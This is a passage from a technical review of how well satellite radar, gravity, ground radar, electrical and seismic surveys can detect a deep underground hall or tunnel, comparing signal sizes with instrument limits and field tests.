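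A working mine in hard rock is a closer match to the reference hall. Singh, Alam and Umar (2026), in *Monitoring and Mapping of fast and slow subsidence*, examined 21 radar images of a copper mine in India from 2023 and 2024. Most of the measurable ground was stable to within 3 mm a year, but the ground sank by up to 105 mm a year in and around one mined-out zone where the surface had collapsed. The researchers saw no clear sinking over the other three zones. This is weak evidence of stability, because their more precise method found no usable reflectors there and the average rates from the other method varied by 7 to 13 mm a year from pixel to pixel. Still, the results suggest that large openings in hard rock may be hard to detect from ground movement unless the roof fails.

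### Looking for an unknown tunnel

Anantrasirichai, Biggs and colleagues (2020) came close to a blind search in *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment*. They trained a neural network on simulated dips over tunnels and coal mines, then ran it on a map of ground movement across the whole United Kingdom from 2015 to 2019. The only tunnelling it found in London was an extension of the Northern line, which the researchers had already used as a test case. Elsewhere, the version trained on tunnels picked out sinking along coal seams, lines of measurement points along roads, and rocky shores where processing errors made the ground appear to rise.

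The network had a false-alarm rate of about 2% on simulated data. It analysed squares 2.24 km on a side, and covering the United Kingdom without overlap would take about 49,000 of them. At that rate, a national search would produce around 1,000 false alarms.

The search also used each point's average speed over the whole period, which makes a short period of digging harder to detect. A single drop of 8 mm becomes 2 mm a year when averaged over four years. The speeds on the British map typically varied by 1.2 to 1.7 mm a year from place to place. The reference hall's 2 mm dip, at 0.1% volume loss, would average 0.5 mm a year and be indistinguishable from that variation. Searching each point's history for sudden changes would probably work better, and Anantrasirichai and colleagues suggested adding such a search.

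### Terrain, water and timing

Trees and crops are the most common obstacle, because leaves and stems move between images. Radar with a wavelength of about 24 cm penetrates vegetation better and stays coherent for longer, but 2 mm of ground movement shifts its phase by only 6 degrees, compared with 26 degrees on Sentinel-1. Fresh or melting snow also destroys coherence, which can limit a mountain survey to the summer.

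Steep slopes are hard to image even when they are bare, because the satellite looks down at an angle, about 32 degrees from the vertical in the Amsterdam study. If a slope faces the satellite and is steeper than this angle, the echo from the top arrives before the echo from the bottom, and the image folds over itself. A very steep slope facing away lies in shadow. Images from an orbit in the other direction often fill some of the gaps, but a narrow valley may hide an adit from both orbits.

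The ground also moves for reasons unrelated to hidden facilities. Old coal mines, landslides and groundwater pumping all make it sink, and it may rise again when pumping stops. In Amsterdam, one spot began to sink faster about six months before the tunnelling machine arrived. Reinders and colleagues thought the likely cause was that builders had just pumped two 30 m deep shafts dry. Such sinking might be a useful clue at a suspected site, but it would be very weak evidence on a farming plain with hundreds of wells.

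The timing of the first image can matter more than other factors. Clay may sink for years after digging ends, but strong rock makes most of its small elastic movement during the digging. If the first image is taken afterwards, there may be no movement left to measure. Archives of suitable images go back to 1992, which helps with older sites, and Happer and colleagues advised collecting baseline images of suspect areas as early as possible. Reusing an old mine may cause hardly any new settlement.

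Lost coherence can itself be evidence of digging. The reference site's spoil would cover three hectares, or about 540 of Sentinel-1's 4 by 14 m resolution cells. In a desert where the surrounding ground stays coherent for months, a fresh heap that size should stand out, perhaps more clearly than the dip above the hall. Quarries and road works cause much the same loss of coherence, so an analyst would still need an optical image to tell them apart.

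### Picking out tunnel entrances

Happer and colleagues also proposed using radar to find adits directly. A radar pulse that enters an adit, reflects off the far end and comes back out arrives later than an echo from the entrance. Ordinary processing treats every echo as coming from the surface, so it misplaces and blurs this one. They suggested forming the image many times, each time with a different assumed tunnel length included in the calculation. If a spot became sharp at a length other than zero, an adit might be there.

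The blurring depends on how the distance to the target changes as the radar flies past. Suppose a drone flies along a 500 m track, passing 500 m from a 50 m long adit. By the ends of the track, the distance travelled by the adit's echo differs by about 5 m from that of a surface echo with the same delay at closest approach, so the two are easy to tell apart. For a satellite 850 km away taking an ordinary image along a 4 km track, the difference is about 0.1 mm, so the adit looks like a normal reflector slightly farther away. Happer and colleagues therefore recommended wide tracks flown near the ground, with views from several directions.

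The idea was tested only in a computer simulation, with a few point reflectors and no cluttered hillside. The new processing showed the adit as a strong spot, while the old processing showed it as a smear. The method had not yet been tried on real radar data, which the paper lists as the next step, so there was no detection rate to report. Real adits also have bends, rough walls and doors, and a closed steel door would stop the pulse at the entrance.

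## Can gravity measurements find the missing rock?

Nothing blocks gravity, and the 156,000 tonnes of rock missing from the reference hall reduce it at the surface by about 66 microgals (µGal). One microgal is 10⁻⁸ m/s², about a billionth of the Earth's surface gravity. A good portable instrument can measure a 66 µGal change, but showing that a hall caused it is much harder.

### Gravimeters and gradiometers

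Most portable gravimeters hang a small mass on a spring and measure how far the spring stretches. The spring also stretches when the instrument accelerates upwards, and no gravimeter can distinguish the two effects. In a moving vehicle, the surveyor has to measure the vehicle's acceleration separately and subtract it.

A gravity gradiometer measures gravity at two points a short distance apart, often one above the other, and divides the difference by the distance. If the instrument is on a moving vehicle, the motion affects both readings almost equally, so most of it cancels. The unit of gravity gradient is the eotvos (E), which equals 0.1 µGal per metre.

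### How the signal weakens with depth

A small mass m at a distance r pulls with a strength of Gm/r², where G is the gravitational constant. A gravimeter registers only the vertical part of that pull, which is Z/r of the total if the mass is at depth Z. Now take a long horizontal tunnel of radius R in rock of density ρ. Each metre of tunnel lacks a mass of πR²ρ, and a thin slice y metres along it is √(y² + Z²) from a surveyor standing above the axis. Adding up the slices of an endless tunnel gives the drop in gravity:

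Δg = ∫ GπR²ρZ dy / (y² + Z²)^(3/2) = 2πGρR²/Z

The gradient is the rate at which this drop changes with distance from the tunnel:

Γ = 2πGρR²/Z²

Doubling a tunnel's depth halves its gravity anomaly but cuts the gradient to a quarter. The anomaly falls more slowly than the usual inverse square because, from farther away, a greater length of the tunnel lies nearly below the surveyor. For a compact cavern at depth Z, both signals weaken faster, the anomaly as 1/Z² and the gradient as 1/Z³.

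The reference hall has the same cross-section as a cylinder 9.8 m in radius, and its centre is 107.5 m down. The formulas give an anomaly of 97 µGal and a gradient of 9 E. But the hall extends only 100 m either side of its middle, which multiplies the anomaly by 100/√(100² + 107.5²), or 0.68, and reduces it to 66 µGal. The gradient stays at about 9 E, because the missing ends would have added almost nothing to it overall. For an aircraft 100 m above the ground, the anomaly would be about 22 µGal and the gradient about 2 E.

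### The hall's signal and the instruments

Happer and colleagues put the limit for a stationary gravimeter at about 10 µGal, which a very careful operator might improve tenfold. They expected a precision of only about 1,000 µGal on a moving platform. They were more hopeful about gradiometers, which had recently benefited from declassified submarine navigation technology and had reached 0.5 to 1 E on ships and aircraft. They calculated that a gradiometer 100 m above the ground could just detect a tunnel 5 m in radius and 45 m deep, but still rated the method's outlook as uncertain.

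More recent figures for stationary gravimeters are similar. Legge's article for the Australian Army, *Subterranean Information from Gravity*, also uses 10 µGal as the practical threshold. Linzer and Linzer (2025) warn in *Guide to using gravity in the detection of underground voids* that manufacturers may quote 1 µGal but 10 µGal is more realistic in the field.

Moving gravimeters have improved only modestly. Everitt, White and colleagues (2026) tested a quantum gravimeter, which uses falling atoms as its test mass, on a 29 m ship (*GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying*). With the sensor fixed rigidly to the ship, its readings were stable to 670 µGal within a run, and whole runs agreed to 160 µGal. In a road test at 100 km/h, the repeatability was about 6,300 µGal. The ship survey resolved gravity features only 300 m across, but their amplitudes were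 15,000 to 40,000 µGal, at least 200 times the reference hall's anomaly.

| Measurement | Reference hall's signal | Threshold or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary gravimeter | 66 µGal | 10 µGal (Happer and colleagues; Legge) |
| Moving gravimeter | 66 µGal or less | 1,000 µGal (Happer and colleagues); 670 µGal at sea and 6,300 µGal by road (Everitt and colleagues) |
| Gradiometer on the ground | 9 E | 0.5 to 1 E (Happer and colleagues); 10 E (Legge) |
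| Gradiometer 100 m up | 2 E | 0.5 to 1 E (Happer and colleagues); 10 E (Legge) |

With a detection threshold of 1 E, an airborne gradiometer could detect the hall from about 155 m above the ground, but with a threshold of 10 E, even a gradiometer on the ground directly above the hall would probably miss it. Averaging time may explain part of the difference between the two thresholds. An aircraft flying at 50 m/s crosses the hall's anomaly in about four seconds, but it has much longer to average out the noise over a large ore body.

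The signal at a gravimeter on the ground is more than six times the threshold, but the threshold is based only on how well a surveyor can measure gravity. It doesn't include the other things that change gravity from place to place, so a ground gravimeter may be a less safe choice than it looks.

### Height, tides and terrain

The first problem is height, because gravity falls by about 309 µGal for each metre the gravimeter is raised. If the ground itself is higher, the extra rock beneath it adds back about 109 µGal per metre, leaving a net decrease of about 200 µGal per metre. A 5 cm error in a station's elevation therefore causes a gravity error of about 10 µGal. Butler (1980), in *Microgravimetric Techniques for Geotechnical Applications*, recommended measuring relative heights to 3 mm, which keeps this error below 1 µGal.

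Gravity readings at a fixed point also change during the day. According to Linzer and Linzer, the pull of the Moon and Sun can change them by up to 300 µGal, and a gravimeter's spring can drift by about 100 µGal a day. Surveyors correct for both by returning to a base station every hour or two and assuming that the readings changed steadily between visits. They also have to correct for latitude, because moving 12 m north or south can change gravity by 10 µGal.

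These corrections are tedious but manageable, whereas terrain is harder to correct for. A hill beside the station pulls the test mass slightly upwards, and a valley lacks rock that would have pulled it down, so both make gravity weaker. Linzer and Linzer modelled a survey on the floor of an opencast pit with a spherical cavity beneath it. The terrain correction reduced the variation in the readings from 1,702 µGal to 68.5 µGal, and the cavity, which had hardly shown before, became obvious.

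That model assumed the rock density was known exactly, but on a real hillside a surveyor has to estimate it. If the stations differ in height by 50 m and the estimate is wrong by 0.05 g/cm³, or 2%, the correction is wrong by about 105 µGal. This error follows the shape of the hill, so an analyst can often recognise it, but it would be easy to confuse with the signal from a hall that ran under a ridge.

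### Variation in the rock

Even on flat ground, the rock is rarely uniform. If the top 60 m is 1% less dense in one place than in the surrounding area, gravity there drops by about 65 µGal, which is almost exactly the hall's signal. A hollow in the bedrock only 2.6 m deep in the middle has the same effect if it is filled with soil of density 2.0 g/cm³.

The width of the anomaly helps to rule out some explanations, because a narrow dip in gravity must have a shallow cause. An entrance tunnel 5 m in diameter, with its centre 10 m down, would reduce gravity by 68 µGal, but the dip would be only about 20 m across at half its full size, compared with about 180 m for the reference hall.

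A broad dip in gravity can have a shallow cause if that cause is itself broad. A soil-filled hollow of the right shape could match the hall's anomaly at every station. More accurate readings would not distinguish the two, because they produce the same gravity. Linzer and Linzer describe a much larger example from the Moray Firth in Scotland, where geologists attributed a gravity low to a mass of granite. Drilling and seismic work later showed that it came from a basin of sediment.

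Gravity measurements can determine the horizontal position of the anomaly's centre and the total missing mass fairly well. An analyst can calculate the mass by adding up the anomaly over the whole map, without knowing the depth or shape of the void. For the reference hall, the total should be about 156,000 tonnes. The analyst could then compare this with the volume of a spoil heap, and agreement between the two would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

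The survey has to extend well beyond the hall and be at least 500 m across, because the anomaly does not fall below about 5 µGal until 250 m from the centreline. Deeper geology usually adds a gradual slope in gravity, which the analyst has to estimate and subtract. At a site in Florida that Butler surveyed, the slope was about 1 µGal per metre. Over 500 m, the same slope would add up to 500 µGal, and a small error in estimating its curvature could create or hide a dip of 66 µGal.

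A deep hall at least allows wide spacing between stations. A 500 m square with a station every 25 m needs 441 readings, roughly a week's work for one operator. That is reasonable for one suspected hill but not for searching a whole country.

### Working out the layout

The larger variant of the reference site has several halls, which a gravity survey would probably show as one. Butler calculated that two parallel cylinders produce separate dips only if they are at least about 1.15 times their depth apart for a gravimeter, or 0.83 times for a gradiometer. At the reference depth, those distances are about 124 m and 89 m. Halls with 30 or 40 m of rock between them would produce a single broad dip in both surveys.

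Gradiometers therefore give a sharper picture, but they are much more sensitive to small objects near the surface. James and Ferreira, in *Geophysical Modelling of Typical Cavity Shapes to Calculate Detection Probability*, modelled a 1 m cube of air 3 m down in limestone. The cube reduced gravity by only 1.3 µGal, about 2% of the reference hall's signal, but its gradient was 8.3 E, nearly as large as the hall's. A person carrying a gradiometer over rough ground might find dozens of signals like this.

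Measuring from the air removes most of this clutter. At a height of 100 m, the small cube's gradient is less than 0.001 eotvos, while the hall's is still 2 eotvos. A gravimeter is therefore better for finding a deep hall from the ground, and a gradiometer is better from the air.

Surveyors sometimes use rules of thumb for how deep a void can be and still be detected. James and Ferreira found published limits of one, two and eight to ten times the void's diameter. No single ratio works for every void, because at a fixed ratio of depth to diameter the gravity anomaly grows in proportion to the void's size. The reference hall is about 5.5 diameters deep and produces an anomaly of 66 µGal, while a tunnel 2 m in diameter at the same ratio would produce less than 10 µGal.

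### Surveys over caves and mines

Butler describes a thorough test that the US Army's Waterways Experiment Station carried out in 1979 at Medford Cave in Florida. The team took readings at 420 stations in an area about 80 m square, with stations 3 m apart in the densest parts of the grid. They returned to the base station about once an hour. After they subtracted the regional slope, the largest dip in gravity over the known cave was 68 µGal.

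The team then drilled at several gravity dips where nobody knew what lay below. Each dip came from a cavity filled with air or clay, or from a pocket of clay in the top of the limestone. The survey missed one fairly large known cavity, probably because unusually dense limestone nearby cancelled its effect. The cavities it reliably detected were 2.7 to 7.6 m deep.

This is good evidence that careful surveyors can measure anomalies as small as the reference hall's, but weaker evidence that they could find the hall. The Florida dips were narrow and stood out within an 80 m square. Over the reference hall, gravity would change by only about 10 µGal between the middle of such a square and its edge. The clay pockets would also be false alarms for somebody looking for a bunker, though an engineer choosing where to put foundations wants to know about them.

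Butler also recounts a European survey that found an abandoned mine. Measurements on a 20 m grid showed a dip in gravity of more than 100 µGal, which led to the discovery of 11 chambers about 5 m down. With 5 m spacing, the surveyors could make out individual chambers and the pillars between them. So gravity measurements can reveal the layout of underground rooms, provided that the rooms are about as far apart as they are deep.

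Legge took two hours to survey a road tunnel about 20 m underground in Canberra with a commercial spring gravimeter. The map showed the line of the tunnel as a blurred band where gravity was roughly 1,000 µGal lower. The cylinder formula implies that a void at that depth would need a cross-section of about 600 m² to cause such a large drop, so terrain may have contributed. Legge knew of no documented case of an army using gravity measurements to find underground structures during a war.

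### The Birmingham tunnel

The best-known quantum test, reported in *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (Stray, Lamb and colleagues, 2022), took place over a utility tunnel in Birmingham, England. It used a gradiometer that drops two clouds of very cold rubidium atoms, 1 m apart vertically. Laser pulses split each atom's matter wave into two paths and bring them together again. The interference pattern depends on how fast the atoms fell, and the difference between the clouds gives the gravity gradient. The same laser light measures both clouds, so vibration affects them almost equally and largely cancels out.

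The tunnel was 2 m wide and 2 m high inside, with concrete walls, and ran under a road between two tall buildings. The researchers measured every 0.5 m along an 8.5 m line, returning to a base station between measurements. Outdoors, the instrument reached an uncertainty of 20 E in ten minutes. The tunnel's signal was about 150 E and the average error during the survey was 17.9 E, which gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.

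The survey located the tunnel's centre to within 0.19 m horizontally. The centre's depth was much less certain, with a best estimate of 1.89 m and a range of 1.3 to 4.2 m, even though the analysis assumed a box-shaped void and started from a realistic soil density.

The tunnel's roof was less than a metre below the road, and the researchers already had plans of the tunnel. The test therefore shows that the instrument works outdoors near buildings, but not that it can find an unknown tunnel or a deep one. At a depth of 100 m, the same tunnel would produce a signal of about 0.1 E, which is 1/200 of the instrument's uncertainty. Even the reference hall's signal of 9 E is less than half that uncertainty.

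### Newer quantum instruments

*Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Wuhan, China, that was closer to a real search. The team had noticed an underground entrance in a small wood and suspected an air-raid tunnel. An ordinary gravimeter had shown a dip in gravity of about 150 µGal. They drove a gradiometer into the wood in a minivan and measured along a 16 m line, where the gravity gradient varied by 414 E and had two separate dips.

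When the site's managers let the researchers in a week later, they found a basement room beside a water reservoir, both about half a metre below the surface. The researchers had estimated from the gravity gradient that the water was 1.81 m deep, and a direct measurement gave 1.85 m. The ordinary gravimeter had not clearly separated the room from the reservoir. However, a moderate breeze rocked the van enough to interrupt measurements, and levelling the instrument took up to five minutes at some points.

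Other recent work uses falling atoms to correct the drift of spring gravimeters. *Joint gravity survey using an absolute atom gravimeter and relative gravimeters* (2025) describes a field trial in China that combined two spring instruments with an atom gravimeter, whose reported standard deviation was less than 5 µGal. *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* (2026) extends the idea to a remote area of 24 km², with daily calibration by a quantum instrument. Better calibration makes large surveys more consistent. It would also help repeat surveys detect a newly dug hall, which would change gravity while the natural rock stayed the same. Groundwater would still change with the seasons, and a 1 m drop in the water table reduces gravity by about 4 µGal in rock with 10% pore space.

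Atom gravimeters help less with a first survey. Legge points out that atoms have no inherent advantage as a test mass, because everything falls at the same rate, and that the best portable spring gravimeters are already about as precise over 100 seconds. For the reference hall, uncertainty about the rock is a larger problem than the instrument's precision.

Gradiometers have more to gain from better sensitivity. Stray and colleagues expected practical instruments to become 10 to 100 times more sensitive within five to ten years of their 2022 paper. A tenfold improvement would reduce the uncertainty to about 2 E after ten minutes of measuring. That is enough to detect the reference hall from the ground, but small shallow objects would still produce similar signals. An aircraft would avoid those signals but would be over the hall for only about four seconds. At the laboratory sensitivity that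 Zhang and colleagues reported, the uncertainty after four seconds would be roughly 40 E, about 20 times the hall's signal at flight height, without accounting for the aircraft's motion.

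## How deep can ground radar, electrical and active seismic surveys see?

In active surveys, the surveyor supplies the radio waves, electric current or vibrations, and so can make the hall's signal stronger. This isn't possible in gravity surveys, which are passive. High frequencies usually show more detail, but the ground absorbs them sooner. From the surface, most of these methods are dependable only in the top 10 or 20 m. The reference hall is too deep for radar in nearly all real ground, and seismic reflection probably has the best chance of detecting it without a borehole.

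### Ground-penetrating radar

A surveyor drags a radar antenna over the ground, and the antenna sends out short radio pulses and records the echoes. Part of each pulse reflects wherever there is a change in the dielectric constant, a measure of how much electrical energy a material stores. The constant is 1 for air, about 5 for dry granite and 81 for water, and waves travel more slowly where it is higher. The roof of an air-filled hall in dry granite would reflect about 38% of the wave's amplitude.

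The delay of a radar echo gives the depth of the reflecting surface if the wave's speed in the ground is known. *Tunnel Detection* (Ballard, 1982) reports a US Army comparison of 28 methods, whose test sites included Medford Cave, the Florida site of Butler's gravity survey. A radar pulse there took 60 nanoseconds to travel down through 3 m of ground and back, a speed of 0.1 m per nanosecond. At that speed, a 100 MHz wave is 1 m long. Radar can usually separate two surfaces about a quarter of a wavelength apart, which is 25 cm at 100 MHz and 6 cm at 400 MHz.

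A tunnel appears as an arch on the radar record because its echo arrives sooner as the antenna approaches and later as the antenna moves away. Pipes and boulders also produce arches. In *Advances in electromagnetic techniques for subsurface infrastructure detection*, Afrasiabi, Rahimzadeh and Keshavarzi (2025) warn that radar cannot determine what a buried object is made of, and that interpretation depends heavily on the analyst's experience.

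### Skin depth

The skin depth is the distance over which an electromagnetic wave in the ground falls to about 37% of its strength. Happer and colleagues give it as

δ ≈ 500 √(ρ/f)

Here δ is the skin depth in metres, ρ is the resistivity of the ground in ohm-metres (Ω·m) and f is the frequency in hertz. The wave's amplitude falls to 14% of its initial value after two skin depths and to 5% after three.

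Ballard (1983), in *Cavity Detection and Delineation Research*, lists conductivities equivalent to resistivities of 1 to 10 Ω·m for saturated clay and 100 million Ω·m for dry granite. Granite in a mountain nearly always has some water in its cracks, so 10,000 Ω·m is more realistic for a dry site.

| Ground | Resistivity | Skin depth at 1 kHz (induction) | Skin depth at 100 MHz (radar) | Corrected radar value |
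|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet clay | 10 Ω·m | 50 m | 0.16 m | 0.34 m |
| Dry granite | 10,000 Ω·m | 1,600 m | 5 m | 120 m |

The correction is needed because the simple formula assumes that moving charges carry nearly all the current. At 100 MHz, dry rock mostly stores electrical energy and releases it, like a capacitor. The skin depth is then closer to ρ√K/190, where K is the dielectric constant, about 5 for dry granite and 40 for saturated clay.

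The round trip to a tunnel 2 m down in the wet clay is about 12 skin depths, and absorption reduces the echo to roughly eight millionths of its original amplitude. In the dry granite, an echo from the reference hall would keep 19% of its amplitude over the 200 m round trip. That is surprisingly promising, but it depends on the rock being very dry. At a resistivity of 1,000 Ω·m, only one twenty-millionth of the amplitude would be left.

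Moisture affects absorption more than any other factor, according to Ballard. Salts dissolved in the water carry current, which lowers the ground's resistivity. Water molecules also twist back and forth with the wave and turn some of its energy into heat. This effect grows with frequency, and the simple formula does not include it.

Scattering weakens the wave even where the ground absorbs very little. At 100 MHz the wavelength in granite is 1.3 m, and cracks, boulders and wet patches of about that size deflect part of the pulse. Some of the deflected energy returns to the antenna as clutter, which can hide the echo from a tunnel. Lower frequencies scatter less, but at 10 MHz the wavelength is 13 m, nearly the height of the reference hall.

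### Radar in the field

The depth that ground radar can reach varies greatly with the ground. Ballard cites penetration of more than 23 m in wet sand in Massachusetts and 70 m in an Antarctic ice shelf, but 1.5 m or less in wet clay. At Vicksburg, Mississippi, army researchers buried plastic pipes in moist, windblown silt to imitate cavities. Three contractors with different radars all missed the pipes 3 m down, and they even missed culverts more than 0.9 m down.

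A thin layer of clay can be enough to block ground radar. At Medford Cave, one team fixed aluminium foil to the cave roof to make a good reflector. They got an echo from the foil through about 3 m of cover, but none where the cover was 7 m thick and included 2 m of clay.

A recent test near Islamabad, Pakistan, is a better guide to hand-dug tunnels. *Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring* (2026) describes repeated 250 MHz scans over the same strips of farmland, before and after diggers made a tunnel from a shaft at the side. They left the soil above it undisturbed, so the radar could not have been detecting a refilled trench instead. The scans showed the tunnel, whose roof was 0.9 to 1.4 m down. At two nearby plots, slightly narrower tunnels with roofs at about 1.5 and 2 m produced no clear arches in the scans.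 An extra half metre of that loam may have been enough to hide them.

*Research on High-precision Detection Technology for Underground Space Information Data* (2024) says ground radar is generally effective to no more than about 10 m. *Forensic geoscience non-invasive detection and characterisation of underground clandestine complexes, bunkers, tunnels*, by Pringle, Ruffell and colleagues, uses the same limit. This is a reasonable working figure, though radar can see deeper in dry sand or rock.

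Radar's great advantage is speed. Ballard estimated that surveying 300 m would take 0.2 person-hours with a radar antenna towed at 3 km/h, compared with 30 person-hours for a gravity survey. At the reference site, a team could use radar to trace an adit under the first few metres of hillside, or to find buried pipes and cables leading towards it.

### Electrical resistivity tomography

Resistivity surveys avoid radar's absorption problem by using direct or very slowly alternating current. The crew pushes metal electrodes into the soil, passes a current I between two of them and measures the voltage V between two others. In the Wenner arrangement, four electrodes stand in a row at equal spacing a, and the resistivity is

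ρ = 2πaV/I

This would be the true resistivity if the ground were uniform. In real ground it is an average, which includes deeper rock as the electrode spacing widens. For tomography, the crew lays out dozens of electrodes, and an instrument takes measurements using many combinations of them. A computer then adjusts a model of the ground until the predicted voltages match the measured ones.

Air hardly conducts, so current flows around an empty hall. At Medford Cave, a Wenner survey with electrodes 12 m apart mapped the cave system as a clear area of high resistivity. A pole-dipole survey, in which one current electrode is far away, can reach deeper. Ballard credited it with detecting a 3 m tunnel 23 m down, the greatest depth of any surface method in the study. The army had also tried automated pole-dipole equipment at real sites, where it detected a known tunnel but found no new ones.

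Pringle and colleagues describe a more convincing search, at an old coal mine in Apedale, England. The mine's operators wanted to find a deeper tunnel, but radar and gravity surveys failed to identify it. The team then laid 64 electrodes, 1 m apart, along the floor of an accessible tunnel and found a patch of high resistivity about 24 m from the entrance. Excavators dug down there and broke into the missing tunnel, which was only 7 m below the electrodes because the team had surveyed from underground.

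The reference hall is a much harder target. Ballard's rule of thumb sets the electrode spacing at twice the desired depth, so a Wenner survey would need a 600 m line to reach 100 m. Theory predicts that a long, empty cylinder with the hall's cross-section would change the voltage gradient at the surface by less than 2% when current flows across it. Natural rock can easily vary by more than that from place to place. Steel in a hall's lining and cables inside it would make the result even harder to predict, because current concentrates in metal.

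### Low-frequency induction

Electromagnetic induction also measures conductivity, but it needs no electrodes in the ground. An alternating current in a coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives currents through the ground. Those currents produce a weaker magnetic field, which a receiver coil measures. Currents flow differently around an empty tunnel than through solid rock, so the tunnel distorts this weaker field.

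Metal produces a much stronger response than a void. In London, Pringle and colleagues found a wartime air-raid shelter less than 2 m down using induction, which worked because the steel bars in the shelter's roof conducted well. They then ran 400 MHz radar over it to locate the supporting walls. The survey took two days.

For deeper voids, Happer and colleagues report a rule from oil and mineral exploration that a structure is detectable from up to about three times its diameter away, provided it is within a few skin depths of the source. The reference hall has the cross-section of a cylinder about 20 m across, so the limit is roughly 60 m, much less than the depth of its roof. Lowering the frequency does not help, because the hall still distorts the field too little to be detected.

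A company called Advanced Power Technologies thought it could double or triple that limit. Its method combined about 100 frequencies, mostly between 0.5 and 50 kHz, so that it could cope with different kinds of ground. If the claim were right, the reference hall would be within range. The company had tested the method over two known tunnels:

| | Alaska mine tunnel | Super Collider tunnel, Texas |
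|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| Depth | 25 m | 55 to 60 m |
| Ground | Uniform granodiorite, about 1,000 Ω·m | Chalk at 30 Ω·m, near a boundary with shale below 10 Ω·m |
| Result | Depth almost exactly right | Depth about right in 1995; a later run was less encouraging |

Both tunnels were ten or more diameters down, so imaging them would have been impressive, but Happer and colleagues were not sure the method had done so. In Alaska, the company took readings 4 m apart along a line across the tunnel, and Happer and colleagues wondered whether the image showed the tunnel or only the resolution of the method. The software might only have located the centre of a disturbance. They wanted the company to try it on simulated data, with gradually harder cases, before any more field tests.

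The Texas site was electrically more difficult. The skin depth in the chalk is 87 m at 1 kHz but only 12 m at 50 kHz, so the highest frequencies barely reached the tunnel. Analysts were still working on the second Texas run when Happer and colleagues wrote, so that run is not evidence that the method failed.

They also objected that groundwater seemed to disrupt the imaging badly, and that a layer of chicken wire on or just below the surface would block it. Sensors also had to cover the whole area above a suspected facility at close spacing. A 500 m square with a reading every 4 m needs nearly 16,000 readings, compared with 441 for the gravity survey of the reference hall. In one of their summary tables, induction was the only method they rated "not promising".

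Surveys that use a distant transmitter still need local sensors. In the Alaskan test, a powerful radio beam produced low-frequency waves by alternately strengthening and weakening natural electric currents in the upper atmosphere. These waves could in principle illuminate ground thousands of kilometres away. But someone still had to place detectors above the mine, and Happer and colleagues thought that person might as well bring a transmitter too.

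### Seismic reflection

A seismic crew shakes the ground with a hammer, a falling weight or a small explosion, and records the waves with a line of geophones. Air is so much lighter and softer than rock that an empty hall reflects nearly all of a wave that reaches it.

Wavelength limits what seismic surveys can detect. Happer and colleagues consider frequencies of about 10 to 250 Hz, with typical wave speeds of 500 m/s in soil and 5,000 m/s in solid rock. Even at 250 Hz, the wavelength is 2 m in soil and 20 m in rock. An object much smaller than the wavelength scatters very little energy, so a smuggler's tunnel 1 m wide would hardly register in hard rock. The reference hall is 20 m wide, equal to the 250 Hz wavelength in rock.

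An echo from the hall's roof would arrive after 40 milliseconds (ms) with the source and geophone directly above it, and after 57 ms with both moved 100 m to one side. Plotted along the survey line, the arrival times form a curve called a diffraction. This curve helps an analyst tell a hall from a flat layer of rock, which returns echoes at nearly the same time along the whole line.

Absorption would be tolerable at this depth. With the near-surface absorption values that Happer and colleagues take as typical, the 250 Hz echo would keep between 4% and 35% of its amplitude, not counting the loss as the wave spreads out. If the crew recorded these high frequencies clearly, it might also distinguish halls 30 or 40 m apart, which a gravity survey would show as one. At 100 Hz the wavelength is 50 m, so the halls would probably blur together.

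Some field evidence supports this. *Tunnel Detection Using Seismic Methods* reports clear diffraction-like echoes over the Moffat tunnels in Colorado, at the tunnels' expected position. However, the researchers knew where to look, and a natural fault or cave can also cause diffractions.

Seismic reflection can be worse at finding shallow voids than deep ones, because the echo from a shallow tunnel arrives while strong surface waves are still shaking the geophones. Ballard reports that results from 81 reflection stations at Medford Cave showed no reliable match with the mapped passages, though techniques for shallow targets were still being developed at the time.

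Seismic refraction did better there. Crews time the waves that travel along the top of a faster layer and look for late arrivals. Six of seven lines over known passages showed delays or very poor signals, but thick soil also caused delays. Refraction cannot directly detect a tunnel below the top of the fast layer, and a 3 m tunnel in sound rock would delay the wave by only about 1 ms.

### Surface waves and border tunnels

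Surface waves, which interfere with shallow reflection surveys, can also reveal a tunnel. A surface wave moves the ground to a depth roughly equal to its wavelength, so the speed of longer waves depends more on deeper ground. Analysts can measure wave speed at many frequencies to estimate how stiffness changes with depth. A tunnel may slow the wave or send part of it back towards the source (backscatter).

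In *Detecting clandestine tunnels using near-surface seismic techniques*, Sloan, Peterie and colleagues detected a tunnel built for the test with both diffraction and backscatter, in ground like that along the south-western US border. They also surveyed several sites in Afghanistan and, according to Pringle and colleagues, located the escape tunnel at Sarposa Prison, which had a cross-section of only about 1 m². The crew towed geophones behind a vehicle and used a falling weight as the source, so a survey took about a day on flat ground.

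These are among the best results for small tunnels, but Sloan and colleagues still described the overall record as limited success, with no reliable solution after decades of work. *Detecting tunnels using seismic waves not as simple as it sounds* (2012) describes a two-year project at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, to learn why seismic surveys find some shallow tunnels and miss others. Noise from traffic and machinery is one limit, because it can drown out a hammer blow. Pringle and colleagues ruled out seismic work at their London site for this reason.

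### Several methods over the same void

Comparing methods at one site is useful because the ground is the same for each. *Analysis of different geophysical methods in the detection of an underground opening* (Orfanos and Apostolopoulos, 2012) compares resistivity, gravity, surface-wave and magnetic measurements over a cable tunnel on a university campus in Athens. The tunnel was 2 m high and 3 m wide, with its top 2 to 2.5 m below the surface.

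Resistivity gave a good image with some electrode arrangements, but another failed to outline the target. Gravity showed the tunnel only after the researchers filtered the data, and they had to discard three of the ten lines because they had saved time by taking only one reading at each point. Surface waves produced a blurred zone of ground with low seismic velocity. The magnetic survey was quick and traced the tunnel most accurately, but it was detecting cables and steel reinforcement.

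This easy test also somewhat overstated how well the methods detect tunnels. Builders had made the tunnel by cut-and-cover, so the resistivity and seismic images showed the whole refilled pit, which was larger than the tunnel and would not exist if the tunnel had been bored from the side.

Ballard's comparison has a similar weakness, because it relied largely on work over natural cavities. Ballard rated pole-dipole resistivity as able to detect a 3 m tunnel at 23 m, and radar, refraction and gravity at about 8 m, all with 90% confidence. But water had weakened the rock well beyond the cavities' open passages, and Ballard warned that a tunnel would probably affect the ground no more than two diameters from its centre. The ratings are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a tunnel in sound rock, at least with equipment of that period.

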